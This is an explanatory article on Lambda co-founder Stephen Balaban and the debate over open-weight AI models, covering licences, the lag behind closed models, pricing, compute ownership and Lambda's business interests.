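# Stephen Balaban and the case for open-weight AI models

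## What are open-weight models, and who is Stephen Balaban?

Stephen Balaban is a machine learning engineer who co-founded Lambda, a company that rents out computing power for artificial intelligence. He was its chief executive until May 2026 and is now its chief technology officer. He favours AI models that anyone can download because he says they speed up progress and put the technology in more hands. His fullest known statement of this view is a short passage from a February 2025 funding announcement, which CRN quoted in *AI And Nvidia GPU Provider Lambda Raises $480M To Boost LLM Innovation*. He does not discuss security or the power of a few closed laboratories in that passage.

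### What a download allows

A modern AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. The model learns them in training, and they determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, explains that running a model generally requires its weights. Whoever holds them therefore decides who may use the model and for what. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. Compute is the processing power that training and inference both need. Most of it comes from GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that manufacturers first designed for video games and that also suit the arithmetic inside a neural network.

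With a closed model, the weights stay on servers that the developer or a partner controls, and users send in questions and get back answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their best models closed, as Nolan reported in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (2026). The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights as files that anyone can download and run on their own hardware, subject to the model's licence.

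That hardware can be a pair of expensive desktop computers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters (roughly, weights) running on two Apple machines with 512 gigabytes of memory each. That leaves about one and a quarter bytes per parameter, so the owner has to store the numbers in rounded form. The model would be far too slow if the computers had to read every parameter for each fragment of text, but it uses only 42 billion at a time. Most people will never own such a setup, but a hospital or a law firm could, and then its records would never have to leave the building. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts this as real progress because the user's data stays out of somebody else's pipeline.

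Anyone who has a model's weights can also change them. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further to alter its behaviour or fit it to a task. Lawfare gives the example of an engineer who retrains a general model on Stephen Sondheim's musicals so that it writes lyrics like his. Some developers of closed models have sold fine-tuning as a service, but they choose which models to offer and which changes to allow. Someone with a downloaded copy can make any change without review, including training away the model's safeguards.

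Someone who downloads a model can also read its weights, watch which parts of the network respond to which inputs, and rerun a test a year later on exactly the same model. But Landay points out that someone with the weights still can't see what the developer trained the model on, or why it behaves as it does.

A downloaded model also keeps running in cases where a hosted one would be shut off, whether by its owner or by a government. In June 2012 Facebook bought Face.com, whose face recognition service more than 45,000 developers relied on, and abruptly shut the service down. *Lambda*, a profile of Balaban's company for the venture firm Contrary (Lekhi, 2025), recounts how the young company quickly released a compatible replacement and had over 1,000 active developers on it within a year. In 2026 a US Commerce Department export-control order forced Anthropic to take two of its models, Mythos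 5 and Fable 5, fully offline, according to Stanford HAI.

### Why nobody can recall a release

The developer of a closed model can change or remove it for every user at once, because the model runs on the developer's own servers. Once people have downloaded open weights, the developer can't change or delete their copies. It can take down its download page, but anyone who has the files can post them somewhere else. Running the model doesn't require contact with the developer either, so the developer can't shut it off remotely. Meta put Muse Spark Open on four download sites on the day of its release, and seven other platforms offered it to customers the same day.

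A developer can try to regain some control through a licence. In its terms for the first three generations of Gemma, its open-weight family, Google reserved the right to restrict use remotely, as the researcher Nathan Lambert noted in *Open Language Models* (2026), a guest lecture at Harvard. That gives Google a legal argument, but no way to reach a model running on a computer with no network connection.

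Model weights can't be recalled once they are released. This helps companies that have built products on the model, but it is a problem if the model turns out to help someone do serious harm. A developer who finds a flaw can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, so the most important decision is whether to release the weights at all. Much of the dispute is about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, existing open models and other tools.

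### Open weights and open source

Many people call any downloadable model "open source". In the strict sense, a model is open source only if its developer releases the weights, the code and enough about the training data for others to study and rebuild it. Lambert, who helped build one such model family, OLMo, uses roughly the same definition. He classes Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek as open-weight, and reserves "open source" for projects such as OLMo and Pythia that publish weights, training data and code. Some developers fall in between. Nvidia, for example, releases much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models.

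Few prominent releases meet the strict standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from the organisation behind the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none includes the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which has maintained the definition of open-source software since 1998. That requirement comes from a separate definition for AI that the OSI adopted in 2024, but the ten criteria Mozilla prints beside the finding are the OSI's older ones for software, which cover matters such as free redistribution and don't mention training data.

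The sixteen notable releases are not a complete list, and some developers do publish their training data. Mozilla's own introduction praises a Swiss public consortium that published its model's weights, data and training code together, and Lambert's list of fully open models goes back to BLOOM in 2022. Landay complains that almost no major lab, American or Chinese, releases its models this way, and that this closes off whole lines of research. Without the data, outsiders can't study how the training text shaped a model's cultural assumptions or audit how fairly it represents different populations. Landay calls releasing the weights alone "open distribution".

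Balaban uses "open source" in the loose sense. In 2025 he credited it with making AI more democratic, and the examples CRN quoted were the models Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Mochi 1. The first two belong to families that Lambert classifies as open-weight. Balaban's remarks about open source are best read as referring to models whose weights people can download.

### Llama and its licence

Llama, the first of Balaban's examples, shows that being able to download a model is quite different from being free to do what you like with it. Meta released the first version in February 2023, Llama 2 that July, Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024. The largest version of Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters. The Hyperdimensional newsletter post *Llama 3.1 and the "Path Forward"* called Llama 3.1 "a frontier, open-weight model", comparable to the best closed systems. The post also predicted that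 the model would become cheaper to use. Any cloud company could offer Llama and would have to compete with the others, whereas the developer of a closed model sets the price alone.

Meta wrote its own licence for Llama. Lambert notes that under the Llama 4 version, a company that builds on the model must display the words "Built with Llama" and put "Llama" in the name of any model it derives, and a separate acceptable-use policy restricts what people may use it for. Meta has sometimes loosened the terms, and with Llama 3.1 it began to let developers train smaller models on Llama's outputs. But the acceptable-use policy alone keeps Llama from being open source, regardless of its training data, because one of the OSI's ten criteria for ordinary software forbids discrimination against any field of endeavour.

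Other developers impose far fewer conditions. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence and Alibaba uses Apache 2.0 for Qwen. Both are standard software licences that let people use, modify, sell and redistribute the work if they keep the notice. Lambert thinks branding rules like Llama's have largely never taken hold in practice, and courts have yet to rule on much of the rest of Llama's conditions.

In July 2025, Lambert said that Alibaba's Qwen had replaced Llama over the previous three to five months as the usual starting point for open research, according to the interview summary in TBPN Digest's *Nathan Lambert* (2025). He said DeepSeek's models were stronger but too big for most researchers to fine-tune, while Qwen came in tens of models, from 500 million parameters up, so a university group with a few GPUs could find one that fitted. Llama 4 seemed to him to be designed around Meta's own needs.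 This is one well-placed researcher's judgement, but download figures, though a loose measure of research use, are consistent with it. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, from the venture capital firm a16z, reports that Qwen became the most widely adopted open family in January 2026, with more than 700 million downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

Meta then wavered between open and closed models. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the first model of a new family, as a closed product. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described it as a clean break from Llama. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised that open models would follow, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported two days earlier that some of the largest models would stay proprietary. In August Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay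 arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Meta released a set of small open models the same day, and said it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Nolan described as its most advanced model on the market at the time.

It did so on 15 October, under the name Muse Spark Open. The licence was again Meta's own. According to Lambert, a company that sells inference on the model needs a separate agreement once it passes a $20 million revenue threshold. There is also a "Built with Muse" rule like the old Llama one. By then Meta had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. Kitson reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) that Alexandr Wang, whom Meta hired to its AI lab from the data company Scale AI, said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance.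 So Meta's policy in late October 2026 was to release strong models but not its strongest. These changes did not affect people who had downloaded Llama 3.1 in 2024, who still have the model.

### Balaban, Lambda and the GPU cloud

Balaban studied computer science and economics at the University of Michigan. He was the first engineering hire at Perceptio, a startup that built face recognition networks to run on the iPhone's own GPU. Apple bought Perceptio in 2015. He and his twin brother Michael founded Lambda in 2012, also to do face recognition. In an interview with Investment Reports (2026), he recalled that his job in the early days was to read new research papers, including the one on AlexNet, an image recognition network trained on Nvidia GPUs when hardly anyone used them for that purpose. Lambda tried several products, including an app that turned photographs into paintings, before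 it settled on selling computers for AI work. It opened its GPU cloud in 2018.

On 5 May 2026 Lambda (2026) announced that Michel Combes, a former chief executive of the telephone company Sprint, would take over as chief executive, and that Balaban would lead technology strategy and product vision full-time as chief technology officer. Balaban was still running the company when he made his 2025 statement on open models.

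A GPU cloud sells time on GPUs. Lekhi puts the purchase price of one Nvidia H100, a standard chip for AI work, at $25,000 to $40,000, and DeepSeek needed more than 2,000 GPUs of a related type for about two months to make DeepSeek-R1. Around the time of the 2025 funding round, Lambda rented out H100s for $1.89 an hour, according to CRN. At that rate, renting one continuously would take about eighteen months to cost $25,000, the low end of the purchase price, and a buyer would also need to supply electricity and space for the chip.

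Lambda's customers can rent a single GPU by the hour, or a cluster of 16 to 512 for as little as a week, with the usual AI software already installed. By Balaban's account, as summarised in TBPN Digest's *Lambda CEO Stephen Balaban* (2025), Lambda has spent around $100 million on software that divides its large clusters into slices, some available for only 15 minutes. Customers supply the model, either one they are training from scratch or one whose weights somebody else has posted for download. Few people own hardware that can hold the largest open-weight models, so Lambda stands to earn money when they rent it.

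## What has Balaban said and done about open models?

Supporters of open-weight models usually make some mix of four claims: openness speeds up innovation, decentralizes AI, improves security, and keeps a few closed labs from holding too much power. Balaban briefly made the innovation and decentralization claims in his own words in the February 2025 funding announcement. He has made no known public statement about security, the power of closed labs, or whether governments should restrict open models. Lambda also made the innovation claim in a 2026 post about a model it helped to train.

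### Lambda and Llama before 2025

At some point Lambda set out to supply GPUs for training an open-source foundation model, a large general model that others adapt to their own uses. Robby and Tim interviewed Robert Brooks IV and Mitesh Agrawal of Lambda's founding team about the plan in an undated podcast episode, *Making Open Source Foundation Models a Reality with Lambda*. In their notes, the hosts describe the plan as support for the wider machine learning community but don't name the model or say how many GPUs it involved, so it is hard to tell how far the plan got. The episode also covers why open source matters for foundation models, but any arguments Brooks and Agrawal made there can't be attributed to Balaban.

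Balaban gave a long interview to the podcast Gradient Dissent in July 2024. *From startup to $1.2B with Lambda’s Stephen Balaban* (Biewald, 2024) lists its topics as Lambda's growth to $400 million in revenue, the future of GPUs, and the effect of AI data centres on the energy grid, but does not list open models.

A month later, Meta's *With 10x growth since 2023, Llama is the leading engine of AI* (2024) listed Lambda, Wipro and Cerebras among the companies that wanted to join a programme giving partners early access to Llama. A cloud company had an obvious reason to want to join, since Llama was approaching 350 million downloads on Hugging Face, more than ten times the figure a year before, and its use through Meta's main cloud partners had more than doubled between May and July. The announcement included endorsements from executives at Amazon, Databricks, Groq and Nvidia. Jonathan Ross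 of Groq, which sells inference on its own chips, declared that "Open-source wins" and complained that he couldn't add capacity fast enough. There was no endorsement from Balaban, so the announcement is evidence of what Lambda wanted to sell but very little evidence of what he thought.

### Balaban's remarks in 2025

The following February, Balaban himself credited open source with making AI more democratic. That could mean that more people get to use AI, or that more people get a say in how it develops. A free chatbot on a closed lab's servers offers only the first, while a downloadable model can offer some of both. Balaban's other remarks are mostly about access to computing power, which suggests that he means use more than control, but he has not said so explicitly.

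In a May 2025 interview, Balaban talked about downloadable models again, this time as a test for computer chips. TBPN Digest published a summary of the interview, not a transcript, so most of the wording is not his. He said a serious rival to Nvidia would have to let customers download any model they liked from Hugging Face, run it or train it further, and then come back to pay for more computing time. He thought no rival chip could do this reliably. He was also describing how an open model produces a paying customer for Lambda.

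In the same interview Balaban described what he calls neural software. Programmers already use AI models to write code, but Balaban expects people in many cases to skip the code and use the model itself as the program. Someone who wanted a spreadsheet would tell the model to behave like one, and the model would draw the grid in text characters and work out the sums internally. Such a program could not have a bug in the usual sense, though the model could still misinterpret the request. Balaban, then Lambda's chief executive, presents the idea in a video on the company's research page, *Building a vision for the AI Developer*.

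Neural software offers an argument for open weights that Balaban is not known to have made. If the model is the program, only people with a downloaded copy can be sure that its developer won't change their software. One of his remarks in the interview even weakens the case for open weights. He said that AI could make Salesforce's sales software cheap to rewrite but that Salesforce would survive, because new companies install it when they hire their first head of sales and their data then accumulates there. If he is right, a closed lab might not lose many customers to a free model as good as its best either.

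By November 2025 Lambda had entirely stopped selling inference as a service, according to TBPN Digest's *Lambda Labs CEO Stephen Balaban on raising $1.5B equity round* (2025), the only known report of the exit. Such a service is the easiest way to use an open model that is too big for one's own computer, because customers don't have to rent a GPU or install anything. Lambda also wound down a hardware business with more than $200 million in annual sales. Balaban presented both decisions as a way to put capital where it would earn more.

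Balaban still expected inference to grow from about half of AI computing to three quarters, and he wanted Lambda to own the machines it runs on. Price competition between hosts, which Hyperdimensional expected to make Llama cheaper for users, leaves the hosts little profit. That may have contributed to Lambda's decision to stop serving open models directly. A developer who can't set up a GPU server now has to buy open-model inference from another company.

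### Olmo Hybrid

Lambda's best-documented work on open models began a month later, when it hosted the training of Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Ai2). Lambert counts Ai2's OLMo models as open source in the strict sense. According to Lambda's *Open model, open metrics*, the main stage of training ran from 25 to 31 December 2025 on 512 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs and used 3 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Further training took until 5 January, and the model came out on 5 March 2026.

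The 6.19 days of the main stage come to about 76,000 hours of GPU time. At the $1.89 an hour that Lambda charged for older H100 chips in early 2025, that time would cost about $144,000, and the newer chips presumably cost more. Lambda does not disclose whether Ai2 paid for them. A university department could just about afford that. But Olmo Hybrid is a small model, with less than a fiftieth of the parameters of the largest Llama 3.1, so its cost is a poor guide to the cost of building an open model that competes with the best closed ones.

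Ai2 and Lambda released the code, training logs, launch scripts and data mix definitions along with the weights. Balaban's examples of open source, Llama and DeepSeek-R1, came with much less, so Lambda has in this case supported a stricter kind of openness than the one he praised.

The Olmo team also used the model to test a different design. Most language models use attention, which looks back over all the earlier text each time the model produces a new token. The team replaced three quarters of the attention layers in an earlier model, Olmo 3 7B, with layers that keep a running summary of the text. These layers help the model track how a situation changes, while the remaining attention layers let it look up exact details. The score on a test of medical questions rose from 41.6% to 48.7%, but gains elsewhere were often much smaller, such as half a point on a group of mathematics tests and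 0.4 points on general question answering.

Lambda credits the improvement partly to "a deliberate infrastructure decision", its move to its own cluster. This is hard to believe, because better machines can finish a training run sooner but don't make a model better at medicine. When Lambda later explains the higher scores, it mentions only the new design.

The same post contains Lambda's clearest argument for open models. It calls them "one of the main engines of progress in AI" and argues that once strong models are open, the community can reproduce the results, improve the training methods and build products faster than any one lab could alone. Olmo Hybrid is only partial evidence for this, because the same group built both it and the model it improved on. It isn't an example of outsiders building on another group's release, though it does give them unusually good material to start from.

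It also gives them a reason to rent GPUs. Lambda invites readers to test its cloud's reliability by repeating the training run, and much of the post is about that reliability. The cluster spent 97% of the time training. The median recovery from a failure took under four minutes, although one long outage raised the mean to 39 minutes. The post is an advertisement as well as a research report, but that doesn't make the published code less useful.

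### "One person, one GPU"

Lambda's slogan is "One person, one GPU". In *AI developers that build the infra they always wanted*, Lambda investor Gradient recalls Balaban using an early form of it, "A GPU for every person". Lambda's website, *The Superintelligence Cloud*, puts the slogan beside the company's mission to make compute as common as electricity and give everyone access to AI. Balaban told Investment Reports in July 2026 that the dream resembles Apple's early dream of a computer for every person.

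The comparison with Apple is limited because people owned their Apple computers, whereas they rent Lambda's GPUs, which sit in very large data centres. Balaban has also doubted, according to TBPN Digest, that AI data centres outside the United States and China are viable, and has concentrated Lambda's spending in North America. His plan would let many more people use GPUs, but a few companies in a few places would still own them.

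Neither Balaban nor Lambda ties the slogan to open weights. The two could be connected, since a GPU is no use without a model to run on it and closed labs don't release theirs. But people can also get access to AI by subscribing to a closed chatbot, as Balaban does. In the November 2025 interview, he described using ChatGPT and Grok to learn about energy markets and data centre construction, and said he now acts on their strategic advice.

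The July 2026 interview is also the closest he has come to discussing the dangers of AI. When the interviewer asked about his hopes and fears, he said that every powerful technology, from fire to nuclear power, does both good and harm, and that people have to deal with the harm. He thinks the record is strongly positive overall, and pointed out that even the poorest tenth of Americans have refrigeration and lighting that royalty lacked in the 1500s. When the interviewer pressed him on whether AI might be different in kind, Balaban said he had been having that conversation since 2013 and still put AI in the same category as the loom and the cotton gin. He attributed the recurring worry to a bias, the fear of uncertainty.

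Someone could agree with all of this and still oppose publishing the weights of a powerful model. Nuclear power is one of Balaban's examples, and governments that welcome it still tightly control enriched uranium. Balaban also has not spoken about regulating models. When he talks about regulation in the TBPN interviews, he means the rules that slow down power plants and grid connections.

### What Lambda stands to gain

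Lambda's financial interest in open models goes beyond the first rental. A company that rents GPUs to run an open model may need more to fine-tune it, and more again once its own customers start using the fine-tuned model. If the company had chosen a closed model, it would have paid the developer, and the developer would have decided whose data centre to use.

However, closed labs also need data centres, and they place much bigger orders. Anthropic signed a $35 billion deal with Lambda for computing at a site in Texas, according to an unnamed source in CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic signs $35 bln computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia*, also citing an unnamed source, puts the term at six years. That averages nearly $6 billion a year, more than eleven times the $500 million in revenue that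 Lambda had just passed in May 2025. Lambda also has a multibillion-dollar agreement with Microsoft, a major backer of OpenAI. Balaban lists frontier AI labs and the largest cloud companies among what he calls Lambda's superintelligence customers.

Lambda gains when people use more compute, whether the model is open or closed. If it has a reason to prefer open models, it is probably that they bring in many separate customers. In November 2025 Balaban called a varied customer base core to the business and criticised competitors for depending on a few big buyers. Nvidia is in a similar position. Artzi (2026) points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that it benefits when many companies train and run models and none of them is strong enough to design its own chips. The Anthropic deal has moved Lambda some way towards the dependence Balaban warned about, and would make a public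 campaign against closed labs awkward.

Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, finds self-interest on every side of this debate. Open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Hugging Face runs the site where people share the models. Academics, Artzi included, need open models for their research. Artzi still thinks there are important arguments for openness and legitimate worries about security. Nearly everyone who knows the subject has a financial stake in it, and that alone doesn't refute their arguments.

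Balaban would have had a business reason to praise open models in February 2025 whether or not they sped up research, so his praise is weak evidence that they do. Better evidence must come from what people have done with downloaded models.

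## Do open weights spread innovation and power?

Advocates argue that open weights speed up innovation because people can study and adapt a released model without paying to train their own, then publish improvements for others to build on. They also argue that companies compete to host the model, which lowers the price of using it.

Mark Zuckerberg made this case for Llama in *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, published in July 2024 when Meta released Llama 3.1. He compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that overtook the closed versions of Unix and now underlies cloud computing and most phones. He argued that companies could fine-tune Llama on their own data and use its outputs to train a smaller, cheaper model, a process called distillation. No vendor could change the model or stop serving it. He said running the largest Llama cost about half as much as running closed models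 like OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Zuckerberg was open about how Meta would benefit. Meta didn't sell access to models, so giving one away cost it no revenue, and outsiders would build tools for Llama that Meta could use too. He also resented Apple's rules for Meta's apps and didn't want a closed AI lab to have the same power over him. He expected Llama to become the most advanced model family in the industry from 2025, which didn't happen. He also expected most developers to start using mainly open models, and that forecast has been more accurate.

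### How far behind are open models?

Open models are about as far behind closed ones as they were when Zuckerberg wrote that many people saw open models advancing faster. If those people were right, the gap should have closed by now. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between each open model's release and that of the first publicly available closed model to score at least as well on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open model and was 93 days behind.

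The research group Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged the leading model by an average of four months from January to late May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. It compared models on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This method is generous to open models, because one counts as having caught up if it wins in just 5% of simulated reruns of the data. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the 2026 lag grew to six months.

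Using different data, Mozilla estimated that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. The data came from the evaluation group METR, which measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take humans. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's results and found that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. In the same fit, task length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but none of the other measurements shows them gaining.

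Public test scores probably make open models look better than they are, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares eight private benchmarks with nine public ones. It measures the lag as the number of months between the first closed model to reach a given score and the first open one. The lag was four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, and it has grown since January 2025. The private figure may be somewhat too high, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosts, which sometimes run them poorly.

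The gap also depends on the task. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3, Moonshot's July 2026 model, immediately topped a ranking for building web pages, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was well ahead on professional knowledge work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven in working out furniture assembly from photographs. These figures all exclude anything the closed labs have built but not released. Four months is a fair estimate for public tests, but probably too low for most real work.

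A short lag means that people outside the closed labs soon get models nearly as good. But closed models reached these levels first, so the short lag isn't evidence that openness sped up progress. Some of the catching up may even depend on closed models. *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026) links to posts by Anthropic and OpenAI on defending against distillation, so both labs evidently think rivals train on their outputs.

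The second step of the argument, that people adapt what they download, has better evidence. Alibaba's Qwen team counts more than 300,000 models that others have built on its about 460 releases (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*). Nobody has shown how many of these models are any good, but a closed lab would be very unlikely to approve that many.

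### Prices and adoption

Open models are cheaper. In September 2026, Mozilla found that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and cost 60% as much. It scored two points below Fable 5 and cost 30% as much as that model. These are list prices per million tokens, so the savings are smaller if the open model uses more tokens to finish a job.

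Mozilla also found that the price of the cheapest model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 flagship, had fallen by a factor of about 60 in 45 months. Better chips and more efficient models would have cut prices anyway, and nobody has worked out how much of the fall is due to open weights. Prices also sometimes rise, as when DeepSeek more than doubled what it charges for output in August 2026.

Competition between hosts has so far done little to lower the price of Kimi K3, though it ought to push prices down further. 华尔街见闻's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, an August 2026 article from a Chinese financial news site, found more than ten companies offering the model, many of them on their own GPUs. Moonshot charged about $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and most hosts charged nearly the same. The article found no evidence that Moonshot had fixed the price.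 But K3's licence requires any hosting business with more than $20 million in annual revenue to negotiate a separate deal, and a host that owes Moonshot a share of its sales has less room to discount.

Most developers who are adding AI to their applications use open models, according to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*. In its May 2026 survey of 1,494 such developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But only 51% of those using open models had them running in a finished product, compared with 63% for closed models. Large companies were much more likely than small ones to have closed models in production, but only slightly more likely to have open ones there. SlashData concludes that the problem is a shortage of good tools for running open models, which a bigger budget doesn't fix. However, according to Mozilla, users of open models complained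 most often about the cost of infrastructure and computing, which Lambda sells.

### The case against a few closed labs

The argument about power is that if only a few labs have the best models, they set the prices and terms for everyone else and can refuse any customer. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that open source would keep power from concentrating in a small number of companies. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a public letter dated 24 July 2026 (Nvidia's copy), made a similar case. It was signed by 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla and a16z.

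The letter argues that when many organisations can adapt and deploy the same model, competition extends beyond model developers to clouds, chips and applications, and that this lowers costs. A customer that has the weights can also switch suppliers and keep what it has built. The signatories want the government to widen access to compute, pay for shared training data and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

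Lambda was not one of the letter's original 25 signatories, but its name appears in Nvidia's updated copy from 11 August and in Microsoft's copy, which has about 270 names. The letter is the only known document in which Lambda endorses a claim about the power of closed labs or takes a position on restricting open models. It lists organisations, not people, and Balaban was no longer Lambda's chief executive, so it isn't evidence of his own view.

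The longer list also includes Amazon, Google and OpenAI, though not Anthropic. Google and OpenAI could sign easily because the letter doesn't ask any company to release anything. The signatures show broad opposition to a ban on open models, but much less agreement that the best models should be open.

Open models now compete for some of the closed labs' most profitable work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, but that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. This competition limits what a lab can charge for work that a cheaper model does nearly as well. Customers whose work only the newest closed model does properly are no better off, because the lab can still charge them whatever it likes.

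### Who owns the computers?

Free weights are of little use to someone who can't run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even stored at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which requires eighteen H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. At the low end of the H100's price range, those chips cost $450,000.

Balaban told Investment Reports that a GPU draws roughly a kilowatt, so giving every person a full-time GPU would require more than 300 gigawatts. By "every person" he must mean every American, since a kilowatt for each of about 340 million Americans comes to 340 gigawatts. Doing the same for everyone on Earth would require about 8,000 gigawatts.

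Lambda aims to have 3 gigawatts of computing under management by 2030. By Balaban's arithmetic, that would power three million GPUs, or fewer than one for every hundred Americans. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures that Enlit World reported. That is an average of 55 gigawatts. "One person, one GPU" in the United States alone would therefore take about six times as much power as all the world's data centres now use.

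Most people don't need a GPU all day. If every American used one for an hour a day, with the hours spread evenly, 14 gigawatts would be enough. That is less than five times Lambda's target and no longer sounds absurd. But Americans would still be renting, and the GPUs' owners could set prices and refuse customers.

Open weights do give those customers other providers to choose from. Three days after unveiling K3 in July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it was so short of computing power, Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. If K3 had been closed, new users would have had to wait for Moonshot to find more chips. Instead, within weeks of the weights' release, they could choose from more than ten hosts running the same model.

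People can run a smaller model at home without depending on anyone else, if they accept an older level of ability. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below the overall leader. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer GPUs match or beat the frontier of a year earlier. Open weights therefore spread control over hosting fairly well among companies that own a lot of chips, but individuals who run their own models get frontier-level ability about a year late.

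### Dependence on a few Chinese companies

Most of the strongest open models come from a handful of Chinese firms, which is awkward if the aim is to avoid relying on a few suppliers. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight. OpenRouter's figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they probably overstate the share of open models. But Chinese models also made up 41% of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a Chinese state news agency report.

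Relying on a downloaded Chinese model is safer than relying on a Chinese online service, since Moonshot can't switch off a copy of Kimi on American machines. But an American company that uses Kimi still depends on Moonshot to make the next version and on the Chinese government to allow its release. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that when Xi Jinping endorsed open source in July 2026, he also called for AI to stay secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing hasn't decided how to balance open source with security and control.

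American companies have started to offer alternatives. On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, a coding model with 1.1 trillion parameters. According to Lambert, Amazon's chief executive told investors that customers want a good open model and worry about depending on China in the long term. Ergo is the best American open model by Raschka's measure, but it was 177 days behind the closed frontier, nearly twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) describes Ergo's licence as generous but not open source.

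A developer of any nationality can also stop releasing weights. In August 2026 Alibaba promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, then its most powerful model (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). In November it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). It had done the same with Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, which Epoch AI lists as available only through an online service.

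So far another company has always stepped in. Qwen replaced Llama as the usual base for research, and Moonshot now leads on ability. But no company is obliged to step in, and anyone planning five years ahead is betting that one will still find it worthwhile to give away a model that is very expensive to train.

### Who pays for a free model?

Open models earn very little for how much they are used. On one platform, they handled about a fifth of the activity between May and September 2025 but received 4% of the revenue (Business Standard, 2026). That is about a sixth of what closed models earned for the same amount of use. Mozilla announced in July 2026 that open models handle about a third of AI use and get 4% of the revenue, but those two figures aren't comparable because the 4% comes only from that platform and period.

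Companies that release models therefore need another reason to do so, such as Nvidia's interest in selling chips. Lambert (2026), in *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*, argues that Nvidia wants companies to build their own models instead of buying from Anthropic or OpenAI. Economists call this commoditizing a complement, which means making what people use with your product cheap so that they buy more of your product. Lambert doubts that this strategy can last indefinitely. He said in his newsletter, Interconnects, that nobody has ever done it with "something that costs a trillion dollars to make".

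Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* suggests three reasons Nvidia might stop releasing open models. The models could compete too well with its biggest customers, its chip business could shrink until it couldn't afford them, or they could become so good that Nvidia decided to keep them to itself. A consortium would let several organisations share the cost, so open models would not depend on one company's plans.

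Moonshot is trying to make hosts pay. It asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). In September Amazon began to offer K3 on revenue-sharing terms, according to *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* from the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体. Meta and Amazon have put revenue conditions in their own licences. Lambert wants to know whether any of these terms bring in significant revenue. If they do, developers may keep releasing strong open models, but users will pay for them through their hosts, and the price advantage will shrink.

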